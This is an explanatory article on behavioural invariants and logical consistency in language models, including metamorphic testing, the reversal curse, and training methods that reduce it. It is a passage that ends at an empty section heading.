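# Logical consistency failures in language models, and whether consistency can replace ground truth

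## What a behavioural invariant is and how one is tested

A behavioural invariant is a relation that a system's outputs on related inputs should satisfy, whatever the correct outputs are. For example, a weather service's stated chances of rain and of no rain tomorrow should add up to 100%, and anyone can check this without knowing whether it will rain. Large language models break many such rules. A model may answer a question correctly but fail its reverse, or accept both a statement and its negation.

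Such contradictions matter to anyone who consults a model for facts or advice. Unlike most errors, testers can detect them without ground truth, the independently known correct answers normally used to score outputs. As models take on questions that people cannot easily check, such as forecasts of distant events, some researchers have tried to evaluate and even train models by consistency alone. How far consistency can replace ground truth remains an open question.

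### Testing without an answer key

The method comes from software testing, where a procedure that decides whether an output is correct is called a test oracle. Many programs have no practical oracle. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, gave the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. A tester can confirm that the path exists but cannot feasibly confirm that no shorter path exists. They proposed deriving a second test from the first. In a network whose links run both ways, the shortest distance from a to b equals the shortest distance from b to a, so the tester runs the program in both directions and compares the lengths. If they differ, the program contains an error, although the tester still does not know the right distance.

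The standard illustration is the sine function, for which sin(x) = sin(180° − x). Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2004), in *Metamorphic Testing and Beyond*, imagine a program that returns 0.8415 for 57.3°. The tester may have no means of verifying that figure, but can run the program again on 122.7°. If the second output is 0.8402, the program has failed. The relation does not tell the tester which output is wrong. (A calculator shows that the first is right.)

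The same paper recounts an experiment with a faulty sine program. The program gave the correct output for all five angles whose sines the testers knew in advance, from 0 to 90°. The testers then used ten known identities to derive further inputs from those angles, and every angle led to at least two violations. One identity exposed the fault for all five angles, while two never exposed it. Passing a metamorphic relation therefore proves little, because the relation is a necessary condition of correctness but may not be a sufficient one. For example, a program that returned 0 for every angle would satisfy sin(x) = sin(180° − x).

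### The general form of a consistency check

A consistency check puts logically related questions to a model and compares the answers with the relation in which they should stand. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, write R for the relation among the inputs and S for the relation among the outputs. For a system f, the check is then

R(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ S(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

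In the sine example, R is the condition that x₂ = 180° − x₁, and S is the condition that the two outputs are equal.

A violation proves that a model has made an error only if the true answers satisfy the invariant. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023), which applies this form of test to systems that outperform people, requires that whenever relation R holds between the inputs, relation S holds between the corresponding ground truths. If every output were correct, the outputs would also satisfy S, so when they don't, at least one of them is wrong. For example, a forecasting model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because no team can win the tournament without doing so. If the model gives 40% for the group stage, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong,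 and this can be known before the tournament is played.

When outputs are numerical, a tester also wants to measure how bad a violation is. A violation metric is zero when the outputs satisfy the check and grows with the size of the violation. For the probabilities p and q of an event and its negation, the obvious metric is the distance of p + q from 1. Paleka and colleagues object that this metric treats the pair 0.5 and 0.6 as no worse than the pair 0.89 and 0.01, since both sums miss 1 by 0.1. In the second pair, however, the model gives a 1% chance to something that its other answer implies has an 11% chance. Their alternative metric is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the stated probabilities.

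### Outputs that stay the same and outputs that change

The simplest relation S is equality. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) calls a model invariant if its output stays the same when the input changes in ways irrelevant to the task, and equivariant if its output changes to match the change in the input. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models with NERO* (2023) gives the example of an object detector: if the object in a photograph shifts five pixels to the right, an equivariant model moves the box it draws around the object five pixels to the right.

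Both kinds appear in the 1998 report by Chen and colleagues, in a test for programs that solve systems of linear equations. Swapping two equations must leave the solution unchanged, while swapping two columns of coefficients must only exchange the two corresponding entries in the solution. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 relations from earlier work, two of which concern the order of a pair of names. Swapping the names should not change a symmetrical relation between them, such as "is married to", but should turn an asymmetrical one, such as "is the parent of", into its opposite.

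Rewording a question calls for plain invariance. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a belief about the state of the world attaches to what a question means, so two phrasings with the same meaning must receive the same level of confidence. Some other relations are inequalities. For example, Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016) point out in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* that adding a keyword to a web search should never increase the number of results. The phrase "behavioural invariant" covers all of these cases because the relation between outputs must hold constant, even where the outputs themselves have to differ.

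### Four invariants

Four relations account for most of the research on logical consistency in language models.

| Invariant | Related inputs (R) | Requirement on the outputs (S) | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | A question that runs from A to B, and one that runs from B to A | If A is B, then B is A | The capital of Chile is Santiago, so Santiago is the capital of Chile |
| Negation | A statement and its denial | Opposite verdicts, or probabilities that sum to one | If it is true that the shop opens on Sundays, it is false that the shop does not open on Sundays |
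| Transitivity | Choices between A and B, B and C, and A and C | Whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | Someone who picks tea over coffee and coffee over juice should pick tea over juice |
| Coherence | Probability questions about connected events | Some single probability distribution could have produced all the answers | Rain with strong wind cannot be more likely than rain |

Reversal, the inference from "A is B" to "B is A", holds only when "is" expresses identity. For example, every dog is a mammal, but not every mammal is a dog. When the answers are probabilities, negation is the smallest case of coherence because it involves only two events, whose probabilities must sum to 1.

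Transitivity differs somewhat from the other invariants, because a violation exposes at least one wrong answer only if right answers exist, and a preference for tea over coffee may have no right answer. Circular choices do show that no single ranking of the options could have produced all of them. That is an error only if the choices ought to come from a ranking.

### How a language model learns and answers

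A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Most chatbots run on autoregressive models, which developers train to predict each token from the tokens before it. During pre-training, the first and longest phase of training, an algorithm runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters, the very large set of numbers that its behaviour depends on, to make the token that actually comes next more probable. Because prediction runs only forwards, the sentence "Santiago is the capital of Chile" trains the model to predict "Chile" from "Santiago", but not "Santiago" from "Chile".

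Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, often using human ratings of its answers. Researchers also use it to teach a model invented facts whose wording they control.

A model represents a text or an image as a list of numbers called an embedding, and a program can compare two embeddings to estimate how closely their contents match. To answer a prompt, which is the text a user supplies, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls the draw. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that the software should always take the most probable token at temperature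 zero, and that chance plays a part above zero. A tester can get a probability from the model either by asking it to state a percentage or by reading the probability it assigns to a token such as "yes", and the two figures may differ.

A model can draw on a fact from its parameters or from its prompt. Suppose a researcher makes up a composer and writes the sentence "Mara Lind wrote the Harbour Suite". The researcher can fine-tune the model on that sentence and later ask who wrote the Harbour Suite, so that the model has to produce the name from its parameters. Or the researcher can put the sentence in the prompt just before the question, which leaves the parameters unchanged. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods by supplying the same information each way. If the model fails this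 reversal and can't name the composer when the sentence is in the prompt, it has failed to use text it was given, whereas after fine-tuning the problem may lie in how training stored the fact.

### Three ways a violation can mislead

Random variation is the most obvious source of false alarms. If the software picks tokens at random, the same question can get different answers on different runs, so a mismatch between the answers to two related questions need not be a logical fault. Setting the temperature to zero does not always remove this variation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes what remains to rounding and batch size. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the sum. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction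 first gives 0.1. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that when two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen. *GYROval* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab obtained 80 different completions from 1,000 temperature-zero runs of one prompt, and 1,000 identical ones after it removed the dependence on batch size.

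Even a perfectly repeatable test can make a small difference in probability look like a flat contradiction. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 55% under one wording of a question and 45% under another. At temperature zero, it answers yes to the first and no to the second every time. Repeated sampling shows more accurately how much the answers differ. Cho and colleagues took all 99,099 groups of related inputs that had failed a check once and ran each nine more times. About 60% failed in a majority of the ten runs, and 28% failed in all of them, so chance does not explain most of the failures, though it may explain a fair share.

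Researchers disagree about how much random variation a consistency test should tolerate. Fluri and colleagues argue that a model that often contradicts itself, even if only through randomness, should not be trusted when the stakes are high. Paleka and colleagues would not reject an election model for giving a candidate a 48% chance of winning on one run and 50% on the next. They count a violation only above a threshold, equivalent to giving two rival parties a combined 110% chance of victory. The two positions are compatible if what matters is the size of the discrepancy, which is a good reason to report the size of violations as well as the number of failures.

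A test is invalid if its two questions do not stand in relation R, and re-running it does not fix this. The path from a to b may differ in length from the path from b to a if the network contains one-way streets. "Will Argentina win the match?" and "Will Argentina lose the match?" are not negations of each other, because the match could be a draw. Such mistakes are common when a program generates the pairs. In the study by Cho and colleagues, one alteration meant as a harmless misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", and a changed answer to that question is hardly evidence of a fault in the model. The comparison of outputs can also go wrong. Asked how Charles I and Charles II are related, a model may answer "son" once and "successor" another time, and both are right. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, concedes that the software that judges whether two free-text answers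 match effectively becomes part of the oracle, and it makes errors of its own.

Cho and colleagues inspected more than 900 flagged violations by hand and found that about 62% were genuine. Badly altered inputs were the most common cause of the false alarms. Of the false alarms they caused, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the genuine violations, so a failure that recurs in every run doesn't prove that the model is at fault. Paleka and colleagues use a second language model to reject any pair in which one question is not truly the negation of the other. Fluri and colleagues mostly test rules that hold without exception. They accept finding fewer faults so that the ones they find are real.

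A stated answer may also fail to reflect what the model represents internally. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) describes how this can happen. When a model must answer yes or no, it computes a score for each word and answers yes if the yes score minus the no score is above zero. Suppose the difference is 5 for a true statement and 2 for its negation. The model has ranked the two correctly, but it answers yes to both because a constant bias towards "yes" has pushed both differences above zero. A negation check records a contradiction. Subtracting 3.5 from every difference would remove the contradiction, although the model would have learned nothing. The same bias can also make a model pass tests it should fail, since a model that says yes to everything never changes its answer when someone rewords the question.

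Villuri and colleagues distinguish this case from two others by examining the model's internal numbers. If the difference in scores carries no information, a researcher can train a probe, a simple classifier that takes those numbers as input. If the probe can tell true statements from false ones, the model has computed a verdict that never reaches the answer. If the probe fails too, it has found no such verdict. The user receives contradictory answers in all three cases, so the behavioural violation is real, but it doesn't establish whether the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Claims of hidden knowledge also need caution, because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses. Where a model writes its answers freely, a classifier may also predict correctness just as well from the wording alone as from the internal numbers.

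## The reversal curse in models trained on "A is B"

A language model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that go from B to A. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They demonstrated it with invented facts because, with real facts, they couldn't know which word order a model had seen in training.

### Invented celebrities

OpenAI's GPT-4 generated pairs of made-up names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time", and Uriah Hawthorne, composer of "Abyssal Melodies". The researchers intended each description to fit only one person. They split the pairs into three sets of 30. Training sentences always put the name first in one set and the description first in another. The third set used both orders, so that the models might learn that such facts hold in either order. Each fact had 30 wordings in each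 order used, for a total of 3,600 short training documents.

Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, in four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They then questioned each model at temperature zero, using ten wordings per fact that had not appeared in training. The largest model gave these shares of correct answers:

| Order in the training sentences | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
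|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because scoring required an exact match, and a long description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. In the reverse direction, picking one of the 30 names at random would score about 3%.

A model that scores zero may still have learned something, since the correct name could have become more probable without becoming the most probable. The researchers therefore gave the models the descriptions from the name-first set and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training data. They found no statistically significant difference in any of the 12 fine-tuned models, three of each size. In one run of the largest model, the correct name had a typical probability of about 1 in 35,000 and the random name about 1 in 29,000. In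 11 of the 12 models, the correct name was on average slightly less likely than the random one.

The reversal curse persisted when the researchers varied the training settings, switched to Meta's Llama-1 model and enlarged the data to 40,000 documents, with 100 wordings of each fact. On the larger data, the smallest GPT-3 model answered 99.9% of questions correctly when both the training text and the question put the description first, but none when the question reversed the training order.

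Another experiment used instructions instead of facts. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of Llama-1 on instructions covering 1,100 question-answer pairs, each telling the model what answer to give to a particular question. One version of the data put the question before the answer in each instruction, and the other put the answer first. For 1,000 of the pairs, the data also included an example of the question followed by its answer. On the other 100, models trained on question-first instructions gave the right answer more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 7% for models trained on answer-first instructions.

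These results all come from fine-tuning, but Berglund and colleagues cite two other studies from 2023 that suggest pre-training has the same problem. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on synthetic data, and those models also failed completely to reverse the facts they had learned. Grosse and colleagues estimated how much individual training examples affect a model's outputs, and found that examples in the same order as the question mattered far more than examples in the opposite order.

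### Celebrities and their parents

To test facts learned in ordinary training, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. It named the parent 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then gave GPT-4 each parent's name and asked for a child. It named the celebrity in only 33% of cases, even though they asked ten times per parent and counted one correct answer as a success. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't identify him when asked for her son.

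The two percentages understate the gap. The 1,573 pairs include only parents whom GPT-4 had already named, so on those pairs its accuracy was 100% at naming the parent and 33% at naming the child. Not every failure is a contradiction, because the prompt allowed the model to reply that it did not know, which leaves its answers incomplete but not contradictory.

This experiment is weaker evidence than the one with invented people, because the researchers did not know what GPT-4's training text contained. They suspect that it seldom mentioned the parent before the celebrity. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals. To check this, the researchers tested Llama-1 models without such training, and these too were much better at naming parents than children. The Tom Cruise example was a poor choice because GPT-4 sometimes got it right with a different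 prompt, as Berglund and colleagues noted in the forum post that announced the paper. They expected more reliable failures with less famous people whose surname differs from their parent's.

### The same fact in the prompt

The reversal curse disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 three worked examples of the task, then one of the invented sentences and a question in the opposite order. Three of the four model sizes scored 100% in both directions. The smallest scored 100% in one direction and 97% in the other. Fine-tuning on the same kind of sentence had left it near zero.

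The prompted test is easy because the model only has to copy the right words from a sentence in the prompt. But it shows that GPT-3 can infer "B is A" from "A is B", so the failure comes from how training stores the fact or how the model retrieves it.

Berglund and colleagues call this a failure of meta-learning, or learning how to learn. People often state a fact in both orders, sometimes in the same document, so a sentence of the form "A is B" makes "B is A" more likely to appear elsewhere. A model that had learned this pattern would raise the probability of the reversed sentence whenever it trained on the original. The researchers also caution against treating the result purely as a matter of logic, because developers train language models to predict what people write, not what is true. The model's predictions of text can still be coherent, because "A is B" and "B is A" are different strings,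 and no law of probability fixes how often people write one given how often they write the other. The inconsistency appears once someone uses the predictions as answers.

### Why next-token training works in one direction

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The model learns to predict text only from what comes before it, so training on this sentence makes the title more probable after the name. It also trains the model to produce the name, but only at the start of the sentence, before the title has appeared. It never trains the model to predict the name from the title, which the model must do to answer "Who composed Abyssal Melodies?"

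Berglund and colleagues suggest that when a model is trained on a sentence linking a name to a title, the update may add information about the title to the model's internal representation of the name. It would also make sense to add information about the name to the representation of the title, but the update depends only on the error in the current prediction, not on questions someone might ask later.

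*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the curse for very small models. In the simplest case, the model is a table of scores Θ, where entry Θᵢⱼ determines how strongly token i predicts token j. Training on the sequence "i j" raises Θᵢⱼ but does not change Θⱼᵢ, which determines the reverse prediction. The proof holds even when the training data shows many other pairs in both orders. The error on the trained sequence can become arbitrarily small while the error on its reverse stays large, so examples of reversal do not teach this model to reverse a new pair.

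Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, derive exact limits for a model that trains on a single two-token sequence, "A B". If all scores start at zero and the vocabulary contains V tokens, then as training continues

P(B after A) → 1, while P(A after B) = 1/V throughout.

Training never changes the scores for what follows B, so all V tokens keep a score of 0 and are equally likely. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, A has a 0.002% chance of following B. This matches the finding that the correct name was no more likely than a random one. Real models have many layers and use the same parameters for many facts, so the proofs do not automatically apply to them. However, Zhu and colleagues observed the same asymmetry in experiments with larger networks.

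Later experiments support the idea that a model learns to produce A from B only if training requires it to predict A. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. This training can reduce the curse, but they found that it works only when the missing words include the entity that the reverse question asks for. Even the successful models seemed to store the two directions separately, so a model that passes a reversal check may not store the fact as a single piece of knowledge.

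### The binding explanation

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found a setting in which autoregressive models can learn to reverse facts, although the proofs might suggest that none can. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, on invented facts in which every person or thing was a single symbol with its own embedding, instead of a name spelled out in tokens. Each relation had an inverse, as "wife of" has "husband of". The training data stated every fact in both directions for one group of entities and in only one direction for another group, and they tested the models on the missing direction.

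The models did well, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.975, depending on model size and the amount of data. This measure averages 1 divided by the position of the correct answer in the model's ranking, so a model that always ranks the correct answer first scores 1. Wang and Sun then gave every entity a name made of two tokens, like a first name and a surname, with ten entities sharing each token. Transformers trained in the standard way on these names answered none of the reverse questions correctly.

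Wang and Sun attribute the difference to the binding problem, a term from cognitive science for the question of how a brain or a network joins scattered pieces of information into one concept. They propose two causes:

- **Inconsistency.** When a model reads "Mary Stone" in a question, it forms a representation of her in its lower layers. When it is about to give "Mary Stone" as an answer, it forms one in its upper layers. Standard training does not make the two match, so what the model has learned about her as an answer may be of no use when a question is about her.
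- **Entanglement.** Similar names activate overlapping parts of the network. An adjustment meant for one person therefore also shifts the representation of another, by an amount that grows with the overlap.

To test these ideas, they built a model that predicts concepts instead of tokens, which forces the two representations together. It reversed many facts but did worse as more entities shared each token. Both results fit the proposal, although the names were artificial and the design required knowing in advance where in the network the concepts form.

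The binding explanation is compatible with the one based on next-token training. Training on "A is B" gives no direct signal for the reverse prediction, but a model could still make that prediction if it had learned inversion as a general rule and could apply it to new facts. To do so, it would need to represent an entity the same way in the question as in the answer. The simplest model studied by Zhu and colleagues keeps its embeddings fixed, which may be why it cannot learn such a rule. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists other proposed causes, including the fragmentation of entities and asymmetries in the data or in the relations themselves.

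### Is "B is A" a fair demand?

Many sentences of the form "A is B" have no valid reverse. A commenter on the forum post *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"* pointed out that "the apple is red" does not imply "red is the apple". A model that reversed every sentence in its training data would learn a lot of nonsense. Zhu and colleagues similarly point out that training methods that treat both directions alike might teach a model "tall is John" from "John is tall".

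Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) argue in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* that even statements of sameness are rarely reversible in ordinary language. For example, "a mental illness is the same as a physical illness" and "a physical illness is the same as a mental illness" differ in meaning. In their view, ordinary language gives a model little basis for treating "is" as symmetrical, though they accept that one might reasonably expect truly symmetric knowledge to be reversible.

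The objection is stronger against the slogan than against the experiments. Berglund and colleagues asked models who composed "Abyssal Melodies", which the training sentence settles, rather than asking them to repeat sentences backwards. Jeon and colleagues state the requirement more carefully. If A stands in relation R to B, then B stands in the inverse relation to A, as "is the child of" is the inverse of "is the parent of". Uncertainty about whether a sentence is reversible also doesn't explain why the correct name gained no probability at all. In the discussion, the researchers argued that even "A mothered B" should strengthen the link from B to A, because it makes sentences such as "B knows A" more likely.

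Another objection in the same discussion was that the curse hardly matters in practice, because facts people care about appear in both orders in the training text. The researchers largely agreed about well-known facts, but replied that someone using a model for original research may depend on recent or neglected findings that few people have written about.

People also recall some things better in one direction. Most can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards, and Berglund and colleagues cite several psychological studies in which backward recall was harder. But they know of no case where people who learned a fact in one order did no better than chance at recalling it in the other. Someone replying in the discussion speculated that people also learn in one direction, but mentally rehearse new facts in both.

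Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, tested whether people who learn a pair in one direction also learn the reverse without being trained on it. Nearly all earlier demonstrations had either trained the backward pairing by accident or shown both items at the same time. In the new experiment, participants learned pairs in one direction only, with a one-second gap between the two items, and still showed robust evidence of having learned the reverse. They matched arbitrary items instead of learning facts from sentences, and they may have rehearsed the pairs silently. Even so, the result counts against the idea that the reversal curse merely reproduces a limit of human memory.

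### Current models

The gap on real facts is now much smaller. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Their direct questions ask for the item that comes later in the original text, and their reverse questions ask for the item that comes earlier. To separate missing knowledge from failed recall, they first checked whether a model could supply the fact when given the original passage up to that point. Among the facts that OpenAI's GPT-5 could supply, it answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse questions with its reasoning switched off. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. These figures are not directly comparable with GPT-4's 33%, since the facts and the scoring differ, and Wikipedia facts may well appear in both orders elsewhere in the training text.

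When GPT-5 could reason before answering, its score rose by 12 percentage points on direct questions and by 19 on reverse ones, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2. Reasoning might help by turning one reverse question into many direct ones, as a prompt from the 2023 discussion did. A reader told GPT-4 to list famous people and their mothers before naming Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, and it usually found Tom Cruise. Calderon and colleagues did not establish that GPT-5 does this, but they found that reasoning mostly helps models recall facts they already store. In models built to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they had failed to recall, and at most 20% of the facts that they did not appear to store.

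The same study found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. That may go too far, because if Oasis is among the options for "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?", a model can start from Oasis and recall the club, which is the direction it learned.

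Models still almost always fail to reverse facts they have learned in only one order. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned three autoregressive models from the Llama and Qwen families in one direction, and the models scored 0–16% on reverse questions. Qwen-3.5, a model designed for reasoning, scored 99–100% on facts about parents and children in the trained direction and 1–3% in reverse, but the test capped its answers at 32 tokens, which left it almost no room to reason. With more room, a model could list candidates and check each one. This works only if the list includes the right name, which is more likely for Tom Cruise than for an obscure composer whose name appeared in a single training document. Altering the training data can also help. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's score on reverse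 questions from near zero to 50%.

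## Training methods that reduce the reversal curse

Next-token training on "A is B" never requires a model to predict A from B. Most remedies for the reversal curse change the training so that it does, and several work. It is harder to tell whether the model then holds one fact it can use in both directions or two separate facts that happen to agree. If it holds two, changing one later can make the model contradict itself.

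### Adding reversed text

The most direct remedy is to train on every text twice, once as written and once backwards. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, shuffled the two versions together and trained models to predict the next token in both, as if reversed English were a second language. They compared several ways of reversing a text:

| Method | Result for "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies" |
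|---|---|
| Reverse every word | Melodies Abyssal of composer the is Hawthorne Uriah |
| Reverse the words but keep names intact | Abyssal Melodies of composer the is Uriah Hawthorne |
| Cut into random segments and reverse their order | of Abyssal Melodies / the composer / Hawthorne is / Uriah |

The first test of these methods used randomly paired entities with code words for names. The training data included every pair forwards and half of them backwards as well, and the test asked for the other half backwards. Standard training scored 0%, so seeing half the pairs in both orders did not teach the model to reverse the rest. Reversing the word order scored 95.8% when names had two words but only 2% when they had five, perhaps because the model learned the names backwards and struggled to put them back in order. Reversing the word order but keeping names intact scored 100% at every name length.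 Reversing the order of random segments also scored 100% if a segment could be as long as a name.

Training on reversed text teaches a model only the predictions that the text contains. In another test, models learned the biographies of 100,000 invented people, each beginning with the person's name. Given all the other details, a model trained on reversed text that kept names intact recalled the full name 99% of the time, compared with 0% after standard training. Given only the birth date, it scored about 0%. In a reversed biography, the name comes after all the other details, so the model learns to predict it from all of them together, not from any one alone.

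The gains on real facts were small. Golovneva and colleagues pre-trained models with 1.4 billion parameters and asked them to name a celebrity when given the name of the celebrity's parent, allowing ten attempts. The model trained the standard way with the same amount of computation scored 3.9%, and the model trained with the best reversal method scored 10.4%.

### Training on masked tokens

Masked training replaces some tokens in a text with blanks and trains the model to fill them in, using the words on both sides. If a blank covers "Uriah Hawthorne" in the sentence above, the model has to produce the name from the title.

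Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, explain the reversal curse as a failure to learn the same probabilities in a different order. For a text of two tokens, the rules of probability require that

P(x₁) · P(x₂ given x₁) = P(x₂) · P(x₁ given x₂).

Next-token training fits only the left-hand side.

Masking does not always fix this. BERT, a masked model from 2018, was trained with about 15% of tokens hidden. At a fixed rate, a long name may never be completely hidden, so the model can rely on the visible part. On a simple retrieval task, fixed-rate masking scored 21% forwards and 22% backwards. Kitouni and colleagues then drew a new rate between 0 and 100% for each example, which sometimes hid the whole name, and the model scored 100% in both directions. On invented biographies, this method also recovered 68% of full names from the birth date alone, compared with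 0% when text reversed token by token was added to the training data.

Kitouni and colleagues tested whether training in both directions makes models reverse one-way relations too, such as "Alice likes Bob". They trained models on chains in which A leads to B and B leads to C, then asked what B leads to and what leads to B. A model that treats every relation as symmetrical can't tell A from C. Models trained on text with the entities reversed made this mistake 44% of the time. The mistake disappeared when a marker set the reversed text apart, and models trained with variable-rate masking never made it.

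### Masked diffusion models

A masked diffusion model is a language model trained with variable-rate masking. It writes text by starting from a row of blanks and filling them in over several steps, in any order. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two widely studied examples, LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion), on facts about parents and children stated in one direction. LLaDA then answered 44–48% of reverse questions correctly and Dream 50–54%, while autoregressive models with the same training scored 1–16%.

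Masking alone doesn't fully explain this. Hiding A in "A is B" trains the model to fill the blank in "[blank] is B". The reverse question is "B is [blank]", where the blank is on the other side, and nothing in the training objective requires success at one to carry over to the other. Jeon and colleagues show how it can do so in a model with one layer. When B is at position j and the blank at position i, B adds

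αᵢⱼ · Y(A, B)

to the score of A as the missing word. Y(A, B) is the strength with which B suggests A, and αᵢⱼ is the share of attention that the blank gives to B. In most modern models, position affects only the attention. Y(A, B) is therefore the same number on either side of the blank, and training on "[blank] is B" raises it for both. The reverse question benefits as long as the blank still pays attention to B when B is on its left. The researchers prove that the attention scores for the two arrangements are positively correlated under certain statistical assumptions.

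A test of this explanation changed only how a one-layer model represents position. With a scheme that mixes position into the stored content, the model correctly answered 11.5% of reverse questions about ten-token sequences. It answered 43.1% correctly with RoPE, which LLaDA and Dream use, and 99.8% with ALiBi, which only adds a distance-dependent constant to the attention score. These results are good evidence for the explanation, at least in a small model.

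But Y(A, B) covers only the prediction of A from B. Predicting B from A depends on a separate number, Y(B, A). The analysis shows storage shared between two positions of the blank, not between the two directions of the fact. Jeon and colleagues also state that their theory does not show that a model derives the meaning of the inverse relation.

Results from He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, make it seem less likely that LLaDA uses a single stored fact to answer differently worded questions. They trained the model on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B" and then on matching questions. It correctly answered 92% of questions worded "Who is A's parent?" but only 47% worded "Who is B's child?" and 25% worded "Whose parent is B?" Rewording the first question as "Whose child is A?", which keeps the same direction, also cut the score to 24%. On facts about companies and their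 chief executives, reverse accuracy was below 1%. He, Wei and colleagues attribute the failures partly to the model filling in names piece by piece, as when it turned "Schermerhorn" into "Bhermerhorn". Hiding whole names at once and adding reversed examples raised the score on "Who is B's child?" only from 47% to 50%.

### The identity bridge

Ma and colleagues kept an autoregressive model and ordinary next-token training, and never stated a fact in reverse. Instead they added sentences that map a person to themselves, which they call an identity bridge. For each couple, the training data contained three kinds of example:

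| Prompt | Answer | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| The name of Alice's husband is | Bob | 6 |
| The wife of Alice's husband is | Alice | 1 |
| The name of Bob is | Bob | 1 |

The test prompt was "The wife of Bob is", with the answer "Alice". A Llama model with 1 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 100 randomly matched couples, answered about 50% of the reverse questions correctly, compared with 0% after training on the forward facts alone. A version for parents and children gave similar results.

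Their proof concerns a one-layer transformer and relies on a known tendency of gradient descent, the standard training procedure. When many settings of the parameters fit the data, gradient descent tends towards one in which the relevant matrix has the smallest nuclear norm. This norm measures the size of a matrix and is low when its rows resemble one another. A simplified version with one couple shows the idea. Let the entries of a matrix record how strongly each person in a question suggests each person as the answer:

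| | Alice in the question | Bob in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Alice as the answer | a | g |
| Bob as the answer | f | b |

Fitting the forward fact requires f to be large, and fitting the identity sentences requires a and b to be large. No training example constrains g, which the answer to the reverse question depends on. The square of the nuclear norm of this matrix is a² + b² + f² + g² + 2|ab − fg|.

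- With the forward fact alone, set f = 1 and a = b = 0. The expression becomes (1 + |g|)², which is smallest at g = 0, so the model learns nothing about the reverse.
- With the identity bridge, set a = b = f = 1. The expression becomes 3 + g² + 2|1 − g|, which is 5 at g = 0 but falls to its minimum of 4 at g = 1.

In the second case, the simplest matrix that fits the data includes the reverse link. The full proof shows that, with two or more couples, the correct reverse answer gets the highest score.

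The proof assumes that the model already represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband". It also treats "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" as equivalent to the plainer "The name of Alice is Alice", but in the real model the plain version never produced reversal. This is probably because the model can learn to copy whatever name follows "the wife of", and so answer that the wife of Bob is Bob. With the plain version, it did this about 60% of the time. Accuracy also fell with name length, from nearly 100% when each name was a one-token number to 10% when names had three tokens.

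Ma and colleagues say the identity bridge adds no information about who is related to whom and is a way to encourage models to learn higher-level rules. The first claim is logically fair, but the second example in their data trains the model to produce the right answer, "Alice", after a phrase that refers to Bob. The model still has to infer that "Bob" can replace "Alice's husband".

### Whether the model holds one fact or two

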